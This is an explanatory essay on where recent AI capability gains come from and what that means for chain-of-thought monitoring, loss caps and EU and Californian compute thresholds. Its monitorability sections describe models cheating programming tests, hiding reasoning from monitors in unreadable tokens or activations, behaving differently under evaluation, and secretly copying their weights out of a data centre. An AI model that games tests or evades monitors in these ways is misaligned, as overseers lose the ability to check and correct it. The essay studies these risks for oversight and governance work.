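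Anthropic's figures suggest the same, though less precisely. On 4 December, its chief science officer replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with a curve that also falls over time. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

So pre-training is contributing again, and anyone who still assumes it has stalled is relying on evidence from 2025. It is less clear that this proves Gwern right. Loss can fall because of more compute, a more efficient architecture or better data, and the loss curve doesn't show which of these was responsible. Only the improvement in data could involve reasoning models generating training material for their successors.

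### Safety work on training, and the trouble with capping loss

If inference gains end up in the weights, work on training keeps its value. The weights that interpretability researchers study would still contain the capability. Regulators who monitor large data centres would still be monitoring the right places, because developers would do their long inference runs there. An evaluator who tested a distilled model with an ordinary amount of inference compute would miss less than in Ord's deployment case, provided the evaluator got access before the company had been using the model internally for months.

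Pachocki wants to go further and limit pre-training itself. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number, it predicts how strong a model will be after pre-training, and lower loss goes with more of the unwritten reasoning that makes models hard to monitor.

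Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. One problem is that it misses whatever RL adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the post, sets out the examples, which use Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
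| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Ord's calculation assumed that Sonnet 3.7 started from the same base model as Sonnet 3.6. The Claude rows give that assumption some support, since the two models' losses are nearly equal.

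凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the other two objections. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable, and so evade the limit with almost no penalty. A limit on pre-training alone would also push companies towards RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards), and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes Anthropic's further concern that developers waiting at the limit could use the time to find better training methods.

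Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring capability and evasion requires tests on the finished system, so even a proposal to pace training needs evaluators.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap on loss would miss. It compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Newer models were still more capable, improving at 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once a cap leaves companies with only post-training and inference to improve.

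Ord attributed 63% to 92% of the gain to longer reasoning, but he was dividing up only the gain that came after pre-training. Ivanov's 52% is the share of all progress that comes after pre-training. Multiplying the two would attribute between a third and a half of recent progress to longer reasoning, though this is a very rough estimate because the figures come from different models and different tests.

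## The view that progress through written reasoning is safer and developers should prefer it

Ord and Gwern both forecast where new capability would come from. Other researchers treat the source as partly a developer's choice. If two routes lead to the same capability, and the model reasons in readable English on one of them, a developer can choose that route.

On this view, developers should prefer longer reasoning to bigger models, and they have reason to be uneasy about distillation. When a developer cuts the failed attempts out of a transcript and trains the next model to reach the answer directly, as Gwern described, a monitor has less of the reasoning to read.

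### Kidd's assessment, agenda by agenda

Ryan Kidd wrote *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* in January 2025 to fill a gap in the curriculum of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Kidd judged the shift to inference "weakly positive" for safety, provided that it didn't bring human-level AI much closer (a year at most, Kidd thought). The expected cost of running the first such systems was one reason. The others varied by agenda:

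| Area | Kidd's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of chains of thought | Better | More of the model's thinking happens in text that people can read |
| Security of model weights | Mixed, better overall | A smaller model is easier to steal, but few thieves could afford to run it at full strength |
| Interpretability | Unclear | There are fewer weights to study, but they may pack in as many concepts, more densely |
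| RL | Weakly good (later retracted) | Training would reward sound reasoning as well as right answers |
| Chip export controls | Need to adapt | Developers may use different chips for training and inference |

Most of the optimism comes from the first row, and it depends on developers continuing to build models that reason in language. Meta had already published Coconut, a method that feeds a model's internal activity back into the model without turning it into words. Kidd thought using such methods in leading models might be "a tremendous mistake for AI safety". Outsiders might not notice the change, since OpenAI was hiding o1's chain of thought from users.

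Kidd had mistakenly expected RL on chains of thought to amount to process-based supervision, which rewards the steps of the reasoning, rather than outcome-based supervision, which rewards only the result. This seemed safer because people would be approving the method too. After a reply from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Kidd withdrew the claim and now counts more RL on chains of thought as bad news for safety, but Kidd's overall verdict did not change.

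The discussion under the post explains why process-based supervision might not have been safer. Rewarding outcomes encourages a model to actually use what it writes, though it may also invent strategies that people can't follow. Rewarding steps instead encourages it to write whatever the grader likes, even if something else produced the answer. Most supporters of readable reasoning therefore now advise against training the chain of thought directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

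### Why hard tasks push some reasoning into text

Kidd hoped that models would think in text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models have to do so on hard enough tasks. The paper's 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

The argument is about the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token, information enters at the bottom and moves up through the layers to the top, where the model chooses the next token. Layers can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. But information can travel from a higher layer back down to a lower one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom.

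This limits how many steps of reasoning can depend on one another. With L layers and T written tokens,

longest chain without writing ≈ L

longest chain with writing ≈ L × (T + 1)

A model with 100 layers that completes one step of a calculation per layer can complete at most 100 steps in a single pass. If the calculation has 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, the model needs at least ten passes and has to write at least nine tokens between them.

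A monitor would learn almost nothing from nine tokens, but real models write far more. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to pre-training on human writing, which inclines models to use a chain of thought much as people use language. They combine the two points in what they call the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and "by default, humans can understand" it. The architecture makes the chain of thought necessary on these tasks, but its readability is a habit that more training could change.

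For example, a model could use ordinary tokens with private meanings. If that helped it reach correct answers, outcome-based RL would reinforce it. OpenAI's o3 has already written some passages that are hard to decipher. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a forum essay, gives "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as an example.

A readable chain can also leave things out. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore score legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) separately from coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). The frontier models they tested did well on both, but those models were reasoning normally, and the researchers say their method doesn't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor. A model could write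 out the harmless part of a hard task and keep a short harmful part in its activations.

How much this matters depends on whether the worst harms require a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them do, especially those that require planning and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying its weights out of a data centre. They concede that other dangerous actions may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes work. An agent that already has the right permissions might do serious damage with one short command.

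They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability falls during a training run, for instance, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They would accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made models much better aligned.

### A smaller model thinking for longer

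In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested whether the choice between a bigger model and longer reasoning affects how well a monitor can do its job. The measure, which OpenAI calls G-mean², is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property of interest, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without that property that the monitor does not flag.

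Suppose a model completes 200 programming tasks and cheats on 100 of them. A monitor reads its reasoning and flags 80 of the runs with cheating and 10 of the honest ones. Its score is the share of cheating runs it flags multiplied by the share of honest runs it doesn't flag, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, as does one that flags none, and flipping a coin scores 0.25. By contrast, if only 5% of runs involved cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would have an ordinary accuracy of 95%.

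The product weights both kinds of error equally. A monitor that caught 96 of the 100 cheating runs but wrongly flagged 25 honest ones would also score 0.72. Many developers would prefer that monitor, because a false alarm does little harm if the system can ask the model to try again.

OpenAI's researchers applied the measure across 13 evaluations. In some, they planted a hint in a question and checked whether the monitor could detect that the hint had changed the answer. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken. In the rest, the monitor predicted a property of the output, such as whether the code cheated its tests.

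Either result was plausible. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. But a small model may not be good at using a chain of thought.

The researchers trained a family of increasingly deep and wide models, spanning a hundredfold range of pre-training compute. They gave every model RL on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, then ran each one at many levels of reasoning effort. They measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME and programming contest problems from Codeforces. To separate the effect of size from the effect of being better at the tasks, they compared monitorability between models at the same capability, estimating values between the effort levels they had measured.

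In general, a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one running at low effort, and was easier to monitor. It also used more inference compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Spending the same extra compute on longer reasoning by the larger model would give slightly better scores but a less monitorable system, so choosing the smaller model can also mean giving up some capability.

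Suppose the large model needs 1,000 tokens for a task, and a smaller model that uses a tenth of the compute per token needs 30,000 to do as well. The smaller model uses thirty times as many tokens and a tenth of the compute for each, so the tax is three times the total compute. Its users might also wait longer for the answer, which OpenAI's comparison doesn't include.

The experiment has other limits, most of which OpenAI states. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the pattern, and the medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend. They measured capability on the same kinds of task as the RL data, and less familiar tasks could change the trade-off, perhaps in the larger model's favour. Models may also behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, as with any such test.

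A more basic limit is that the swap works only where a smaller model can match the larger one. Where it can't, a developer at the frontier would have to give up some capability, which is a much bigger sacrifice than paying more for electricity.

Other findings from OpenAI support the preference for long reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were generally more monitorable, and two large RL runs did little damage to monitorability. Separate OpenAI work found that models have limited ability to control what their chains of thought reveal. Smaller models have less of this control, and it is weaker over longer reasoning.

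A funder who accepted this view would put more money into monitoring, and into AI control where it relies on reading a model's reasoning. They would also fund work that keeps developers making progress through readable reasoning, since that monitoring loses much of its value if developers switch to other methods.

### Why no developer wants to pay alone

The main objection is that competition will push developers away from written reasoning. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable designs, but a company that did so alone could lose to cheaper rivals.

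Their main worry is "neuralese", in which a model feeds long lists of numbers back into its own first layer. Writing a token discards most of what the model has just computed, because a token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary. Neuralese keeps that information and removes the bottleneck that Korbak and colleagues' argument relies on.

Nobody knows how large the advantage would be. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the report's three co-authors, describes an informal survey of technical AI safety people. Their median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reached human level, though the guesses varied hugely. The essay's own guess is that developers would probably abandon readable reasoning if neuralese were more than about three times as efficient. Both numbers are little more than hunches, but together they suggest that developers'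 goodwill won't be enough to keep reasoning readable.

There is also a precedent in process-based RL, which safety researchers once favoured. As a commenter points out in the forum discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, it went out of fashion mainly because outcome-based RL worked better. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*), although OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2025.

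Delaney and colleagues reply that the remedy should match the size of the tax. If it is small, companies could agree among themselves. If it is larger, a government could require monitorable reasoning in advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. If these measures would drive development abroad, countries would need an agreement and a way to verify compliance. Even a voluntary agreement between companies may need government help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns that some forms of coordination between companies to slow AI progress are legally difficult without it.

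An agreement could also backfire. If it collapsed after a few years, developers might put all their compute into the newly allowed designs at once and cause a sudden jump in capability. The essay's author still leans towards trying for an agreement, but is less sure than when the project began.

People who want an agreement also disagree about what it should restrict. The forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that companies use a model internally only if testers who try hard to make it carry out sophisticated sabotage can't get it to do so without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use interpretability as well as the chain of thought, so a company could adopt neuralese if it had another way to see what the model was doing.

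A reply to the post objects that this test comes too late, because by then the company has paid for the model and badly wants to use it, and its staff will argue over whether the test was fair. The evidence may also be weak at first, since a new architecture might only make unwritten reasoning improve faster from one model to the next. The difference could take several generations to show up, and by then the company would be committed to the design. The reply proposes limiting architectures now, before anyone has invested much, and keeping the sabotage test as well. This plan seems sounder because a limit on architecture is easier to check than a disputed test result, though it would not help with ordinary transformers whose text becomes unreadable.

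Disclosure is less demanding for companies. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have them report "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of computation a model can do without writing any of it down. For a standard transformer, that is the L in the formula above. The reports would cover both internal prototypes and released models, and outsiders would verify them. Companies would also publish how they trade performance against monitorability. OpenAI has promised to include monitorability results in the reports it publishes with new frontier reasoning models. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, recommends disclosing four indicators and finds that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

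Researchers could also reduce the tax. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, and reading its reasoning in response, improves monitorability most when the original reasoning was short. A developer could run a large model with short reasoning and ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a post-training stage that increases the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, or how much each reveals about the other. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, and it also helped models that hadn't been degraded. If the method works at full scale, developers could repair some of the damage from other training without giving up a larger model. It requires a written chain of thought, so it offers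 little protection against neuralese.

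## Whether training-compute thresholds still catch the models that matter

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which AI developers owe extra safety duties. This works well if new capability comes mainly from training. If it comes mainly from inference, a developer can stay under the threshold and use longer reasoning to make up for the smaller training run. With distillation, the developer's total compute probably does exceed the threshold, but regulators may learn little about the model until it goes on sale.

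### Why regulators chose training compute

A regulator who wants to prevent large-scale harm has to identify the few risky models early, ideally before training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the best measure available for this. Researchers had found that more training compute predictably lowers a model's loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the compute before a run begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies the paperwork. Capability tests track risk more closely, but nobody can run them until the model has been trained.

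Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needed. Flagging a harmless model would be a fairly minor mistake because it would only lead to some unnecessary testing, whereas a dangerous model that fell below the threshold might get no scrutiny.

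They also recommended counting pre-training alone. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of, so leaving it out made little difference. That advice is now outdated, because a rule that counted only pre-training would have missed the roughly half of Grok 4's training compute that xAI spent on reinforcement learning.

### The lines now in force

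Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test unless the developer shows otherwise. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

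The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do the count. For many language models, a developer can use the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer should make this estimate before the main run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line.

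These duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers for breaking them. The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

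President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but his successor revoked the order. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses the same threshold and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Unlike Heim and Koessler's proposal, SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run.

### How much inference makes up for a smaller training run

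The size of the loophole depends on the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Ord gives an example in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs as well as one trained with 10^27. Four tenfold increases in inference stand in for three tenfold increases in training. More generally,

equivalent training compute = T × k^e

where T is the compute actually used for training, k is the multiple of ordinary inference, and e is the number of tenfold increases in training that one tenfold increase in inference replaces. In Ord's example, e is 0.75.

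Ord also cites a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives one rate for most tasks and another for maths and coding, where inference keeps helping for longer.

| Estimate | Increase in inference | Increase in training it replaces | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's example | 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3- to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
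| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100- to 1,000-fold | about 100-fold | 0.67 to 1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, maths and coding | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The rows agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Pistillo and Villalobos took their figures from the same Epoch AI study, which Villalobos co-wrote, and Ord's example is only an illustration. The study also came out before developers began using RL to train models to reason at length, so the rate may be better now. Ruiloba Portilla's more recent data suggest that it is. On GPQA Diamond, using fourteen times as many tokens made up for a training run one-tenth the size, which puts e at about 0.87, though on a single test.

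At these rates, a 10^24 FLOP model needs between 10 and 100 times the usual inference to match a model at the EU's threshold. Ordinary customers can use that much inference, since Sonnet 3.7's best scores on competition mathematics took up to 30 times as many tokens as its base model used.

Ord's jump to 10^27 is much harder. It takes between a thousand and a million times the usual inference, and outside maths and coding it may be impossible with any amount. Pistillo and Villalobos report that gains on most tasks level off once inference has replaced about a hundredfold increase in training, so a 10^24 model would stop improving at roughly the level of a 10^26 one. Ord accepts that these plateaus exist but expects developers to push them back. Ord's evidence is that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But those are different models, so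 the comparison doesn't show how much inference alone can improve either one.

Extreme increases in inference are also more affordable than they sound if someone needs them only rarely. Ord suggests that a user could scale up inference 100,000-fold on a handful of important tasks and run everything else normally. A company would struggle to build a mass-market product that way, but a group planning one attack wouldn't need to.

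### DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

Caparelli Piochi puts R1's training compute at 3.5×10^24 FLOP, a factor of 2.9 below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If e is between 0.5 and 1, three to eight times the usual inference makes up that difference, and reasoning models routinely use that much. A threshold of 10^26 is 29 times R1's training compute, so making up the difference would take between 29 and 800 times the usual inference. The lower threshold is therefore easier for a model like R1 to get around, because R1's training compute was already close to it.

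Inference was only one reason R1 could match o1's published results while staying below the training-compute threshold. DeepSeek also gave R1 a good deal of RL, and released it about four months after OpenAI announced o1, when other developers had already seen what was possible. Training methods also become more efficient every year, which Heim and Koessler expected to weaken any fixed threshold even without reasoning models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training compute, so outsiders can't say how large a training run R1 showed to be unnecessary for those results.

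The European Commission can also designate a model like R1 as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. But the Commission has to notice the model first. According to its 2025 guidelines, only the compute thresholds oblige a developer to notify it, until it adopts further benchmarks. A developer designated this way takes on the extra duties only once the Commission has told it of the decision. For an open-weight model, that could be months after people all over the world have downloaded it.

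### How the EU's Code of Practice treats inference

In a survey of threshold laws, Ansari marks the EU regime "silent" on inference and concludes that none of the laws attaches an obligation to inference. Ord writes that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to take inference compute into account. Both describe the same regime, so one of them appears to be wrong.

The Code supports Ord. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which gives developers a way to demonstrate that they are meeting the Act's requirements. Inference comes up at several points:

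- When developers assess risks, they should consider the computing resources that will foreseeably be available at inference.
- They must run lighter tests at chosen trigger points throughout a model's life, and a rise in inference compute is one of the suggested triggers.
- In full evaluations, they must try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by adjusting its test-time compute. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it.
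- They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if a material change in capability, such as one caused by more inference compute, undermines their case that the risks are acceptable.

These provisions leave developers a lot of discretion. A company could base its trigger points on time or training compute and leave out inference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is also voluntary. A company that doesn't sign can show compliance in some other way.

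Ansari is right that inference after release doesn't count toward the 10^25 threshold, although inference during training does if the developer uses it to produce private training data. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models that the Act already classes as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold must consider what customers could do with a larger inference budget. The developer of a model like R1 has no such duty under the Code unless the model qualifies by another route, even though inference matters more to whether that model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

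### The most capable models still cross the line

A threshold can miss R1 and still catch the models most likely to do something that no earlier model could. Ord has done much to publicise the loophole, but he doesn't want to abandon thresholds. Models with large training runs also benefit from longer reasoning, and Ord expects the most capable models to keep using a lot of training compute.

Grok 4 gives a sense of the distances involved. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on its post-training, and roughly the same again for pre-training brings the total to about twenty times the EU's line. A developer who stayed just below the line would need 20 to 400 times the usual inference to make up the difference. By then it would have matched only a Grok 4 that wasn't reasoning for longer itself. (Ord thinks the RL half of that compute bought surprisingly little, which would shrink the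 gap somewhat.)

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, accepts that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. It still considers compute the best early signal, provided regulators use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to mark a fixed level of danger.

A fixed threshold stops singling out the top 10 or 20 models as training runs grow. Compute for frontier training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months or so. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass that threshold within months. In a statement on the *AI Act Documents* page, the Code's chairs said they had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned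 that the threshold might soon stop fitting that purpose.

Raising the threshold to cover fewer models would make the inference loophole worse. A low, outdated threshold catches many models that pose little special risk, but the only models it misses are those that need a great deal of inference to approach the frontier. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 9×10^25 FLOP, add long reasoning and compete with the best systems without facing the extra duties by default. Regulators who expect progress to come from inference therefore have a reason to accept covering too many models, or to raise the threshold only if they add another test.

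### Ways to repair the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators convert any inference compute above a standard amount into its training equivalent and add it to the model's training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should normally use about 10^11 FLOP at inference. If it uses 10^15, they treat the excess as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which puts the model at 10^26 FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

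The example shows how hard this would be to administer. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four, and the exchange rate is so uncertain that an error of that size could decide whether a model is covered. The baseline is a bigger problem, because a typical model of that size uses 10^11 FLOP or a little more to produce a single token. An ordinary reply of a thousand tokens would therefore use at least a thousand times the standard amount. A workable rule would need a much better definition of normal use.

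It would also give up much of what made training compute attractive. Customers often choose how long a model reasons, so a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be covered. Pistillo and Villalobos also worry about enforcement, because even quite small models could qualify in maths and coding, and there are hundreds of them. Caparelli Piochi's declared maximum budget avoids some of these problems by fixing the amount in advance, though it belongs with rules on inference itself.

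A simpler fix would be a lower threshold for reasoning models. Ord suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, as well as any model above about 10^24 whose developer has trained it to use long inference. This would cover R1. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 by the end of 2024, so the list would have been manageable then. Ord worries that two thresholds would be harder to apply than one. The higher threshold might also become redundant, because most leading developers now train their models to reason. The lower one would end up covering nearly everyone, and the number of covered models would grow quickly.

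Capability triggers are closer than compute thresholds to what regulators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes treating a model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. That bar rises automatically as the best models improve, and it applies equally well whether the performance comes from pre-training, RL or inference. The definition also covers whole systems, so a modest model inside very good software could qualify.

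The EU could adopt something similar without rewriting the Act, because Article 51 already defines the class by capability and lets the Commission add benchmarks. Ord notes that SB 53 has no equivalent provision. Capability tests have the drawbacks that led Heim and Koessler to prefer compute. They come late, take work to run well, and give results that depend on how much inference the tester allows. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties might also make little effort to get a good score. These are good reasons to keep the compute threshold as an early warning and use capability tests to catch the models it misses.

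The most radical change would be to regulate companies instead of models. Ord raises this possibility, citing a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan on what they call entity-based regulation. A regulator might select companies by revenue or total AI spending and require each one to manage the risks of all its work. This approach depends least on the source of progress, because a company would have the same duties whether it spent more on pre-training, RL or longer reasoning for customers.

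A company-based rule would be weakest against a small or foreign company that built something dangerous cheaply. SB 53's revenue test has a mild form of this problem, since a developer with little revenue avoids the heaviest duties however capable its model is. A company-based rule therefore works better alongside a capability trigger than in place of one. The big advantage of a company-based rule is that it can cover models that aren't for sale.

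### Models that cross the line inside the company

A compute threshold should still capture progress that comes mainly from distillation, because the Commission's guidelines count the inference compute used to generate training data if that data stays private. The count includes discarded attempts, so if a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the estimate.

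But the guidelines exclude the compute used to train a "teacher" model whose outputs the developer uses. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5×10^25 FLOP and never releases it. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of training data for a student model at 2×10^11 FLOP per token, which adds 2×10^23 FLOP to the student's total. If the student's own training takes 6×10^24 FLOP, its total is 6.2×10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 even though training the teacher took five times that threshold.

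The result changes if the company generates a hundred attempts for each one it keeps. Generating the training data then takes 2×10^25 FLOP, which alone puts the student over the threshold. So the guidelines catch the intensive kind of distillation that Gwern and Ord have in mind, but can miss ordinary copying from a large hidden teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos call this hidden teacher an "incognito" model. They suggest regulating any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, because reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed by up to about 90%. Caparelli Piochi, whose proposed reforms don't cover distillation, would have developers disclose which models theirs were distilled from. Regulating students by their teachers' compute seems better because it doesn't rely on another rough conversion factor, but regulators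 would have to know that the teacher existed.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari found that the threshold regimes currently rely on self-reported compute and that no regulator has an independent technical way to check that companies have disclosed every relevant run. Erben and colleagues discuss partial remedies, including whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters.

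Even an honest developer may not have to disclose much before release. Ord reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only when a company puts a model on the EU market. Ansari cites legal research finding that the Act also covers AI systems used inside companies, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what those duties would mean for inference. The early-notification rule helps if the company plans to sell the model, but it seems to do little about a teacher model that the company plans to keep for internal use.

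Ord worries that a company could repeat the cycle of long inference and retraining several times while the public version stayed the same. Policymakers wouldn't know whether progress was speeding up, and the eventual release would be more of a shock. OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 included an internal model that did better than anything it had released, but OpenAI published those figures voluntarily.

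Some of the disclosure Ord wants already exists in weak form. Under the EU's Code, a developer's report on a released model must outline how the developer plans to improve that model over the next six months, including by using other AI models, and how more advanced models might differ. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next tier of risk. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. These reports give the AI Office some warning, but the descriptions can be "high-level", and they concern what a company expects to build more than what it has built.

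SB 53 comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. This requirement applies whether or not a model is released, so it could cover an unreleased teacher model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The summaries would be more useful if developers also had to report how capable their best internal model was, and if someone outside the company could check. A funder who expects progress to come mainly from distillation should probably fund work on that kind of reporting rather than another attempt to find the right FLOP threshold.

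## Whether control of weights, chips and data centres still limits who has the capability

Legal thresholds decide which developers take on extra duties, but they don't stop anyone from obtaining a model. Other policies are meant to restrict access by keeping weights from thieves, advanced chips from rival states and cloud computing from suspicious customers. These policies make most sense if a model's ability sits almost entirely in its weights and only a huge data centre can produce it. If the ability also requires heavy inference, someone with the weights still needs enough chips to run them, but those chips needn't be in one place.

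### How many copies the same chips can run

A developer that has just finished training a model can use the same chips to run it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that they could run "millions" of copies at once. Ord treats this number as a key quantity for governance, because it determines how much a new system can do in the first days after training. For a given set of chips,

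copies at once = total compute per second / compute per second used by each copy

Suppose a developer's chips can run a million copies of a human-level model at ordinary levels of inference. If the model needs a hundred times as much inference per task to reach human level, the same chips can run only 10,000 copies at the same speed. The developer could instead run all million copies at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei expects AI systems to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The chips would do the same amount of work per day either way.

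Ord estimates that the number of tasks falls to 1% of what an equally powerful pre-trained model could do. That is probably too low, because the pre-trained model would be bigger. Developers usually increase weights and training data together, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square root of training compute. At the exchange rates given for legal thresholds, a hundredfold increase in inference replaces a 10- to 100-fold increase in training. The pre-trained model would then have 3 to 10 times as many weights and need that much more compute per token, which raises the figure to 3% to 10%.

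Even so, the first months after a human-level system appeared would depend on how many copies could run and how much they cost. A million copies that cost less than human workers would earn large profits, which could pay for more chips and more copies. This reinvestment would start much more slowly with ten thousand expensive copies.

The delay wouldn't last, because running costs fall. If the compute needed for a task fell thirteenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the fall in prices, the same chips that ran 10,000 copies could run about 36,000 after six months and 130,000 after a year. At a fivefold yearly drop, they could run 50,000 after a year. The number might grow more slowly than this, because part of the price drop comes from thinner profit margins, which don't free up computing power.

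The small number of copies also limits job losses more than it limits AI research. Ten thousand copies can't replace much of a national workforce, but they would probably outnumber the researchers at any AI company. A developer that put them all on AI research could speed up its own progress with no noticeable effect on most of the economy.

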